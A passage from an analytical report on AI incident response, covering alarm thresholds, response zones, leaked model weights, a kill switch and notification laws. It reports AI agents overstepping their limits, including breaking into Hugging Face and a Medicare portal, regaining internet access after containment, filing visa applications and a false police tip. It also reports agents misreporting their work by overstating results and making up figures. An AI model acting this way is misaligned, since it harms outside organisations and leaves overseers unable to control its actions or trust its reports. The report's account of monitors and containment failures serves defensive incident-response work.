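The ten cases can expose faults in the flowchart but can't show how often it would be right. The researchers chose the cases, applied their own criteria and knew how events had turned out. Two of the cases, both Russian, overlap. The set includes no sample of everyday malfunctions, so it can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate. The question about immediate threats decided none of the ten outcomes. The military case would have met several of that question's conditions, but the researchers had already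 excluded it as out of scope. An invented version of the ricin case, in which AI had helped with the poison, would have led to immediate escalation. None of the ten cases involved stolen weights, so the rule on stolen weights hasn't been tested on a real theft.

The results also contain contradictions. The framework is supposed to cover every field of use, but the test discarded the military case, potentially the most severe of the ten, because it was military. For the Grok and psychological harm cases, one part of the paper says the combined harm was severe enough to escalate, while another says neither case reached level 4 and only the spread across borders led to escalation. A duty officer with an hour to decide could easily reach inconsistent answers too, since even the people who wrote the questions did.

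### Why incidents get missed

Gomez and colleagues used the test and a review of existing rules to identify four causes of missed or misclassified incidents. One cause is waiting for confirmed harm, because a developer that can't track its stolen weights may never be able to confirm an injury.

Judging each event alone can hide a major incident. California's catastrophic-risk threshold counts deaths and damage from a single incident, and a regulator that scored the Grok pictures one at a time would have found millions of minor incidents and no major one. Grouping events helps, but the time limits can prevent this. Analysts linked some of the Russian incidents months or years after they happened, and the framework cannot reopen a period that has expired.

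Legal wording can also be impossible to apply quickly. An on-call engineer can count how many accounts received a dangerous answer, but can't settle whether the answer breached an obligation under EU law that protects fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues recommend that regulators and developers agree on measurable stand-ins beforehand. For a housing advice chatbot, one might be the number of users it wrongly told that they had no right to appeal against an eviction.

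The remaining cause is a lack of definitions and data, which better thresholds would not fix. The severity scale used in the test measures tangible outcomes. It does not properly cover emotional dependence or distorted beliefs, and it makes no allowance for children. The lack of data is even harder to fix. Three of the four incidents behind the Russian cases produced no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems, and intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors had to connect them.

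### An alarm for harm that never stops

Distributed harm could set off an ordinary trigger every week, so it needs a different kind. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying financial firms, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses go outside the normal range. This *tolerance trigger* responds to a change in the harm.

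Suppose a chatbot provider receives an average of 100 reports a week about harmful medical advice. If the reports arrive independently and at a steady underlying rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. For an average of 100, that is 10. An alert at three standard deviations above the baseline comes at:

100 + 3 × √100 = 130

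The count would reach 130 by chance alone in about 0.2% of weeks, or roughly once in eight years. But a provider that tracked 200 such counts, for different harms and languages, would get a false alarm about every two weeks. Real reports also tend to arrive in bunches, for example after a television programme about chatbots. If this bunching doubled the standard deviation to 20, even a single count would cause three or four false alarms a year.

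The rule detects large jumps quickly. If the underlying average rises to 150, there is a 96% chance of an alert in the first week. If it rises only to 110, the chance is about 3% a week, and the alert takes 29 weeks on average. A running total would detect this smaller rise sooner. Each week the provider adds the number of reports above 105, or subtracts the shortfall if there are fewer, without letting the total go below zero. An average of 110 adds about 5 a week, so an alert set at a total of 50 would come after about ten weeks.

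Slow growth in reports can go entirely undetected if the baseline rises with it. If reports rise by 1% a week and the provider recalculates its baseline each week as the average of the previous four, reports will stay about 2.5% above the baseline, even after they have doubled.

| Week | Expected reports | Baseline | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98 | 127 |
| 35 | 142 | 138 | 173 |
| 70 | 201 | 196 | 238 |

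Reports double in 70 weeks, yet the expected number always stays more than 25 below the alert level. Chance might push an occasional week over it, but the next week's count would usually be lower and staff would probably dismiss the alert. The running total would also fail if its starting point moved in the same way.

With the baseline fixed at 100, expected reports would pass 130 in week 27. But a fixed baseline causes false alarms when a service grows, since twice as many users will probably send twice as many reports even if the product is no worse. The provider can count reports per million users instead. It should still watch the total, because more injured people need more help even when the rate stays the same.

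How the provider sorts reports can matter more than where it sets the alert level. In the invented case of the 3,000 patients who stopped their medicine, suppose 1% complain, which makes 30 reports over six weeks. Those five extra reports a week, on top of the usual 100, have only about a 6% chance of setting off the alert in that time. Now suppose the provider counts complaints about stopping medicine separately and normally gets four a week. The alert level for that category is 4 + 3 × √4, or 10, and the same 30 reports have about a 96% chance of reaching it. That category alone would also produce a false alarm about every two years.

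Somebody has to decide which categories to count and what level is normal, and each developer now does this for itself. OpenAI's figure is a share of weekly users. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe forms in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Nobody can tell from those two numbers which product does more harm. Gomez and colleagues therefore want common categories first, then continuous monitoring, and only then agreed tolerances.

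A developer that sets its own baseline can also hide a problem. If it starts counting after a harmful update, the injuries become part of the normal level, and if it makes the complaint form hard to find, reports will fall. A regulator could require a baseline from before the update and an explanation whenever the developer raises that baseline. It would also need a separate limit on total harm, since a tolerance trigger would not activate if a steady 500,000 people a week showed signs of serious mental illness.

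## Drawing the response zone around access, copies and affected systems

Once a trigger starts a response, someone has to decide which people, systems and model copies it covers. Nuclear planners map their response zones years in advance, but responders to an AI incident have to decide during the incident, often using logs that belong to several companies.

They could do so in four steps:

1. List every route by which the model can act or somebody can run it.
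2. List what each route has touched.
3. Name who can close each route, and how fast.
4. Sort the results into three groups: act now, prepare and watch.

No single source sets out this whole procedure, but published advice or the history of a real incident supports each step.

The list of routes should cover much more than the public product. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for restricting AI models after release, advises developers to keep control over access and to take care where partner companies hold the weights. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives reasons to include internal use, since staff often test versions that lack the public model's safeguards. An insider could pass such a version to a foreign government, and a capable enough model might copy itself to an outside server. The list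 should also include backups and any models trained from the affected one.

An outside system counts as touched if the model entered it, took data from it, or used it to store or relay something. Systems used for storage or relaying are easy to overlook because they are not the attack's final target. But in the Hugging Face break-in, files in a storage account at a third company helped investigators work out what had happened, according to OpenAI's technical report.

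O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance who may order a restriction. After the break-in, OpenAI promised to clarify who decides to pause activity, isolate systems and restart them. Any estimate of how fast a route can close should include the time needed to reach that person, since closing it with a one-minute switch could still take six hours if the only manager allowed to use the switch is asleep.

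The three groups are adapted from the IAEA's rings around a reactor, which differ in the action that people inside them should take:

- **Act now:** anything with confirmed contact, and any open route through which harm could arrive before somebody could check it and close it.
- **Prepare:** likely targets, and systems connected to an affected one, with no sign of contact yet.
- **Watch:** systems that the model could reach but that have no known connection to the incident.

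Suppose an AI agent has stolen a password that a supplier shares with a hospital. The hospital should change the password before searching its logs, because the search takes two days and the agent could use the password within minutes. If the supplier's only link to the hospital is a spreadsheet it emails once a week, the hospital can prepare without interrupting anything.

Working out the response zone beforehand is probably cost-effective. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible projects, and incident-response playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness. The group was small, and some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services.

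### When a copy has left the developer

O'Brien and colleagues limit their advice to models that a developer serves over a network, because the restrictions they describe are largely unenforceable for open-source models. The same restrictions are also largely unenforceable for a stolen copy.

Meta lost control of the weights of its LLaMA language models in 2023. It announced the models on February 24 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the link used BitTorrent, which has downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server to switch off.

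By March 10 a programmer had published software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. Three days later, a Stanford team announced that it had trained the same model to follow instructions for less than $600. The team had Meta's permission to use the weights, but its method would have worked equally well on a leaked copy. Meta could have started a search from its list of approved researchers on the day of the leak, but two weeks later the list was of little use for finding the copies or the people altering them.

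The leak of Meta's first Llama model is better evidence about containment than about harm. Nobody has publicly traced a disaster to the leaked files, and in July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

A smaller leak followed in January 2024, when a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy was watermarked. A watermark can help a developer identify whose copy was leaked, but not recover it.

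Few confirmed thefts of a leading company's weights have become public since then. Distillation, which copies a model's abilities through its answers, is better documented. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so many might not have looked suspicious on their own, and the response zone had to be the network of accounts.

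Other companies can still help contain a stolen copy. A website that hosts files can compare each upload with the stolen file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. But compressing the model or training it a little further changes the fingerprint. A cloud provider knows who is paying for a group of powerful chips and can cut that customer off, although it often can't see what the customer is running.

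Defenders can also act without finding any copies. The developer still has the original, so it can test which weaknesses in common software the model is good at finding and give the software's makers time to fix them. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more strictly.

Here is how the Dublin theft might look after a few days of investigation:

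| Route | What it has touched | Who can close it | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's login | The developer's weight store | The developer, in minutes | Act now |
| The copy in São Paulo | The data centre and anyone attacked from it | The data centre's owner, in hours or days | Act now |
| The copy on a file-sharing network | Unknown downloaders | Nobody completely, though websites can remove links | Act now on links, and prepare likely targets |
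| The developer's own service | Its ordinary customers | The developer, in minutes | Watch |

The developer's service is the easiest access route to close, but closing it helps least. A developer under pressure to do something visible might close it anyway.

### The chance of finding every copy

Suppose investigators know of 20 copies and have a 90% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all 20 is:

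0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

So they would fail to recover the full set about seven times in eight. The result depends heavily on the number of copies.

| Copies | Chance of finding all, at 90% each | Chance of finding all, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

To have a 90% chance of recovering all 20, investigators would need a 99.5% chance of finding each one.

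The searches might not be independent. If the seller's phone contains every buyer's name, investigators will tend to find either all the copies or very few, and their chance of a complete recovery could be as high as 90%. The phone may therefore deserve more effort than any single copy.

Recovering only some of the copies still reduces the risk. On average, the investigators would find 18 of the 20 copies. If each copy has a different holder, and each holder has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the overall risk falls from about 18% to about 2%. The 2% figure is probably too low, because the people who hide their copies best may also have the most harmful plans.

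Investigators will seldom know how many copies exist, but they can estimate the number from two separate searches, as ecologists do for fish in a lake. Suppose the police find 12 copies and cloud providers find 10, 6 of which the police also found. The providers found half of the copies known to the police, so they may have found half of all copies, which would put the total at about 20. The two searches together found 16, so about 4 would still be missing.

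This works only if the searches are independent and every copy is about equally easy to find. Both searches would miss a drive in somebody's desk drawer, so the real total is likely to be higher than the estimate.

### When an account holder misuses a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model can at least cut off access to it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that was using Claude to break into organisations' computers. In November it published an account attributing the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each attack.

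Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it judged this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It did not say how many accounts it had closed.

Under the four-step procedure, the accounts and the organisations that the attackers had entered would go into the "act now" group. The rest of the 30 or so targets would prepare, because the attackers had already shown an interest in them. Other banks and chemical companies would watch. Claude's ordinary users would be outside the zone, even though they used the same model on the same servers.

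The model's own records were an unreliable guide to what it had accessed. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes overstated its results, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so responders need the victims' logs as well as the developer's. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's public account lacked technical details, such as network addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own systems. Without these, a victim that Anthropic had missed would have had trouble discovering that it belonged in the response zone.

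Closing accounts is only one of the measures available. O'Brien and colleagues describe five, which a developer can combine.

| Measure | Example | Who else loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account or a group of accounts | Innocent users caught in the group |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of outputs per hour | Heavy users |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter dangerous answers, or shorten the text the model can handle at once | People with legitimate uses for that capability |
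| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications | Customers who built such applications |
| Shut the model down | Withdraw it from the market, or destroy it | Everyone |

A frequency limit would have slowed the espionage campaign, in which Claude often made several requests a second at the campaign's peak. At two requests a second, an attacker makes 7,200 an hour. If each account were limited to 100 an hour, the attacker would need 72 accounts to keep up that pace. Opening that many is possible, but it gives the provider more chances to notice suspicious activity.

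O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this kind. A company raises its hourly limit, and users discover they can now run agents that used to stall after a few minutes. Journalists then find the agents being used to destabilise a small country, and other agents are found stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for several months while it identifies the attackers and improves its tracking.

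It exempts safety-critical customers that it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies that use the model for a narrow purpose. It also contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss a fallback system they can use in the meantime.

Without the exception, the restriction could cause another emergency, for instance at the 40 clinics that use a model to sort urgent referrals. But anyone who stole an exempt clinic's password would also keep full access, so the exemption should cover only sorting referrals.

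Some customers will need a fallback because the affected model is too dangerous to leave running even for them. The clinics might switch to an earlier version, if it doesn't have the same fault, or go back to having a nurse read the referrals. Either option needs a rehearsal. For example, a nurse who hasn't sorted referrals for two years will be slow at it. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to state in their contracts that restrictions are possible, so that customers know to prepare.

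Even with all this in place, a developer may hesitate to restrict a model. Doing so can lose the developer money and damage its reputation, and less careful competitors may take its customers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want the industry and its regulators to agree on a common approach.

### What OpenAI's agents reached

An agent that breaks into other companies can be stopped where it is hosted, like any other hosted model, but responders also have to find out which systems it entered. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the most complete example so far.

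OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. They gained full control of at least one machine and administrator access to a group of connected machines. They took passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They altered one such collection, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live product.

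Other parties were affected to very different degrees. From July 9 to July 13, the agents used the account of one user of a company that the report calls only "Organization 1" for storage. OpenAI found no evidence of an effect on the company's own systems. At Modal, the agents took over one customer's application and used it as a base, but Modal said that its platform was intact. If they had broken into the platform itself, every Modal customer would have belonged in the zone. OpenAI listed four outside accounts in late July. The agents had only read from two of them, and OpenAI counted the other two as a relay and a data store.

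Neither company could have established the extent of the incident alone. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face passwords among the files in the Organization 1 account.

When OpenAI passed this on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those passwords during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. These matching details connected the two investigations. If either company had deleted the files to clean up quickly, the connection could have taken much longer to find.

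The reported number of agents also grew. Early accounts described one or two, perhaps because two models were involved. A review by METR, which tests AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board. One model can run as hundreds of agents at once, so responders who count models may search far too few logs.

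### How the review of past runs widened the zone

OpenAI then reviewed older training and test runs. In September it disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In some, models had put files on public hosting services without permission. In another, a model searched for other people's exposed access keys and, when it could not get the earnings data, made up the figures.

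The review also found that an agent had entered an Australian Medicare portal without authorisation in June, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

Some of the people affected were OpenAI's own users. Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei* reports that in 53 cases agents had uploaded ChatGPT users' pictures to outside image-hosting services. The links were not publicly listed, and OpenAI had removed most of the material. The company had separated the pictures from the users' accounts before the agents received them, which protects privacy but probably makes it harder to work out whose pictures they were.

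Outsiders also found some incidents. Transluce, an independent AI research lab, identified agents that seemed to come from OpenAI and had tried a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website. Transluce also saw unusual activity on other federal and state websites, but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI. A website's owner can investigate strange traffic without knowing whose agent sent it, so the response zone should include the owner even before the source is identified.

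Estimates of the total vary by source. California's lawsuit against OpenAI describes the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The number of organisations that OpenAI has notified is a different measure, because one incident can affect several organisations and a notified organisation may have suffered no harm.

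### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

Even within one company, OpenAI took more than a week in July to find and stop every copy of the model that drove the break-in. It halted the test on July 20 and reported that all work involving that family of models had been shut down by July 23. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model itself and of models derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down another, little-used version, according to OpenAI's technical report.

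OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, introduced in November 2026, that tracks model workloads across the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each research job gets an identification number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing any output. Once somebody orders a job to stop, the software refuses its requests. If Control Room itself breaks down, the software refuses every job.

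The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores recent permissions so that it doesn't have to check permission afresh for every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The 35 seconds that OpenAI's kill switch takes begin only when the order reaches Control Room, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A research job's ordinary code may also keep running, although it can get no more output from the model. The system also cannot remove a program that an agent has already left on somebody else's server. It covers research, while OpenAI's public services have their own means of taking a model down.

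An incident on September 20, before OpenAI announced the system, shows how much of the delay can come earlier. An agent in training reached an outside chatbot and sent it at least 20 questions, including one about the capital of France. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the contact, and a staff member acknowledged it within three minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and it took more than two hours for somebody to stop it by hand, according to Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*.

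OpenAI already had a rule for such alerts, described in its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a very severe alert is false. If staff had followed this rule in September and had Control Room to carry out the order, the agent would have stopped about 46 minutes after the first contact. But the monitoring had not always rated this kind of event as severely as OpenAI expected, so the rule may not have applied.

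The difference can be large. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. That averages about 2.4 a minute over five days. At that rate, agents would take one or two actions in 35 seconds, about 110 in 46 minutes and about 370 in two and a half hours. Agents work in bursts, so they could take many more actions than average in a given 35 seconds.

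### Too wide or too narrow

OpenAI had drawn one zone too narrowly earlier in July. On July 5 its staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had internet access again. The response had covered the damaged service but left the agents that damaged it free to continue. In late May another team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, but according to OpenAI, the leaders of the July 5 response did not understand its significance.

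After the break-in became known, OpenAI broadened its response considerably, pausing research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. It says that meeting its new security standards has brought great cost and delays. A developer can reasonably accept that for its own research. A response this broad would be harder to justify if it cut off hospitals, or if it meant warning so many organisations that most of them stopped reading the warnings.

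A planner can draw a separate line for each action instead of choosing a single width. Suppose a missed intrusion would cost a company €2 million, and any of the three measures below would prevent that loss. Under the rule for weighing triggers, the threshold for each measure is then that measure's cost divided by €2 million.

| Action | Cost | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|
| Change passwords | €5,000 | 0.25% |
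| Search the logs thoroughly | €40,000 | 2% |
| Shut down for a day | €500,000 | 25% |

A company with a 5% chance of an intrusion should change its passwords and search its logs, but stay open. The 5% figure is invented, but the more disruptive an action is, the narrower its zone should usually be.

The zone should shrink when a thorough search finds nothing. If a company has a 20% chance of having been affected, and its search would detect 90% of intrusions, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2.4%. If the search would detect only 30%, the chance is still about 15%. A company with poor logs should therefore stay in the zone longer, even if its search also finds nothing.

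Investigators can also misread good logs. Mediafax reports that when an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, OpenAI's monitoring sometimes treated this as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside world, even though requests had gone out. A bank still has systems to check after a failed attack.

The zone should widen if a stolen password also works elsewhere, the logs have a gap, or a copy of the model turns up in an unexpected place. Discoveries by outsiders are especially informative. If Transluce finds five incidents and the developer's own review found only two of them, the developer has probably missed many others too.

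An earlier starting date should also widen the zone. OpenAI's alert came on July 19, and the main break-in began about ten days before that. But OpenAI has confirmed that its agents wrote a file to Hugging Face on May 26, the first they are confirmed to have written to any outside platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was part of the July incident, and a search that went back only to July would have missed it.

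## Deciding whom to notify and how fast

When a search widens a response zone, it adds people who have not yet heard about the incident. Someone has to work out whom to notify, what to tell them and how long the message can wait.

| Audience | What it needs first | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Those who can contain the incident | An account, job number or file fingerprint to act on | Minutes, on suspicion alone |
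| Those whose systems or people it touched | What to lock, what to search for, and from what date | Hours, before anyone knows the cause |
| Regulators | The known facts, the gaps, and who else may be affected | A day, with updates |
| The public | Anything people can do to protect themselves | When they can act on it, or after repairs |

These times are rough suggestions, and no law sets them. The people who can contain the incident should be notified first because it grows while they wait. A cloud company that has to stop a customer's job needs the account number but not an explanation of why the agent left its test. A hospital whose systems an agent has entered needs more detail, such as the network addresses the agent used and the date it arrived, because the hospital has to search its own logs.

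Warnings can also help an attacker. If the developer in the Dublin theft issued a press release on the first morning, the contractor would have time to wipe a phone holding buyers' names. But the developer could give the stolen file's fingerprint to cloud providers that same morning without alerting anyone else.

If the operator has already halted the agent responsible, there may be no attacker whom a public notice could alert. But the agent may have found a vulnerability in someone's server, and describing it publicly would help other intruders until the owner fixes it. The owner should therefore be told immediately, and the public after the fix.

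Software companies already handle newly found flaws in roughly this order. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for flaws that AI discovers, in which the software's maintainers decide who learns first. But OpenAI's *outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lets the company publish a flaw if, for example, the vendor agrees, the vendor can't be reached, the law requires it, or there is credible evidence that someone is already exploiting it. In that last case, attackers know about the flaw, so silence mainly keeps other defenders from protecting themselves.

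### The Medicare portal

Notification went wrong at almost every stage of an incident in Australia. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by the agency Services Australia.

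The agent got the portal's server to run its commands without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government says the portal held only aggregate statistics.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Canberra) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
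| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email | 85 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber security centre | 89 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and central cyber and AI offices know | 93 |
| September 22 | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 96 |
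| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 98 |

For up to 55 days, neither OpenAI nor Australia noticed anything. For at least the next 29 days, OpenAI knew but Australia did not. The message then took nine days to get from a mailbox to the central offices.

OpenAI found the breach during a review of past runs that it began after the Hugging Face break-in. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, says that the review covered 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. That helps explain why the company took until August to find the incident, but not the next four weeks, which OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.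 Lehane accepted that the company should have been "a lot faster".

Some checking was reasonable, because a developer that warned every organisation its software flagged would send many false alarms. But OpenAI could have asked Services Australia to help. The agency had the server's logs and could have closed the security hole while the investigation continued.

The way OpenAI gave notice caused further delay. It reported a "security vulnerability" to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, at 2.42 am on a Thursday, Canberra time. Nobody at the agency saw the email until Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

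The agency's staff spent the next few days confirming that the flaw existed. That would have been sensible for an ordinary bug report, but this email also described an intrusion that had already happened. A call to the national cyber security centre might have made the difference clear in a few minutes.

The nine days did little damage in this case because the agent had already gone, but they could have been disastrous during a live attack. At the average pace of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the first 36 hours alone would have allowed about 5,200 more hacking actions.

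Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until the September 22 briefing, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The government has since closed the portal and moved its data. Its inquiry is also examining why Australian agencies failed to detect the breach themselves.

European officials had heard about other incidents much sooner. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies briefed the European Commission on their summer break-ins before making them public. The EU has a law on the subject and an AI Office that receives such reports, whereas in Australia OpenAI used a general mailbox. This may not fully explain the difference, but a named desk for incident reports costs little to set up.

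### Telling the public

On September 16, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It defines misalignment broadly as behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI released six reports on its models' behaviour with the framework, but Tom's Hardware points out that none appeared to cover the Medicare breach.

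Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible case, and the safety and alignment teams then investigate it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify an outsider, go on a slow track with no fixed timetable. The Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

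The public may therefore wait longest to hear about incidents that affected somebody outside OpenAI. That delay is defensible if the affected organisation is told promptly and needs time for repairs, but much harder to defend if the organisation is also waiting to hear. OpenAI has said that it will alert Singapore's agencies and companies immediately once it is confident that an incident has occurred, but Lehane did not commit to a deadline. Even if this promise had applied in August, OpenAI could still have taken the 29 days without breaking it, by saying that it was not yet confident.

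The affected organisations usually decide whether the public learns their names. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI generally withholds identifying details where this protects them, and leaves them free to speak publicly. A small company whose server is still vulnerable has good reason to want its name withheld. A government may want the same, partly to avoid embarrassment. The Australian documents show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

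### Event, detection and notice

Anthropic had similar delays. In October 2026 it disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. If Anthropic had spotted the first applications in May, it might have prevented those in August.

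The false tip to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, came from another test. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). One page collected tips about unsolved murders. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the model wrote that it remembered seeing somebody in the area who matched a description, and left the name and contact fields blank. The website marked the tip as spam, and the tip never reached investigators.

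Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police department called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The delay was 81 days in total, including nine after Anthropic found the tip.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | 84 days |
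| Police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

Under a rule requiring notice within 24 hours of detection, Australia would have received notice about four weeks earlier and the police about eight days earlier. Both would still have waited roughly two months, because the developers had not looked for incidents. As with disease outbreaks, most of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to report.

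A single search may not be enough either. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 test runs missed a separate batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR, according to SecurityWeek. The batch included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, three months before the earliest incident the company had initially reported.

### What the laws require

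Most reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they do nothing about slow detection. They also apply only to events that meet the relevant law's definition of an incident.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | In force |
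| EU Code of Practice | Providers that signed it to the same bodies | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Little practical effect yet |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers to the state | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |
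| White House demand | AI developers to federal officials and those affected | Immediately | Not a statute |

Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Sidhu and colleagues give the same periods for Article 73, except that the article has no separate category for cybersecurity. They also note that in California a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

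An amendment to the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, which include some that screen job applicants or control medical devices, so its deadlines will probably matter little before those dates. The amendment did not postpone Article 55.

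Once Article 73 applies, companies may not have to report everything twice. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the Commission's draft guidance means that a provider that already reports under equivalent EU laws, such as DORA for banks, would generally have to report under the AI Act only breaches of fundamental rights. Similar incidents could also go into one report if it met the deadline for the earliest incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A provider could then file a single report for an agent that made the same mistake on 20 websites.

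CNA reported in September that the United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Narrower rules may apply. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. Neither kind of rule would clearly have covered the false police tip.

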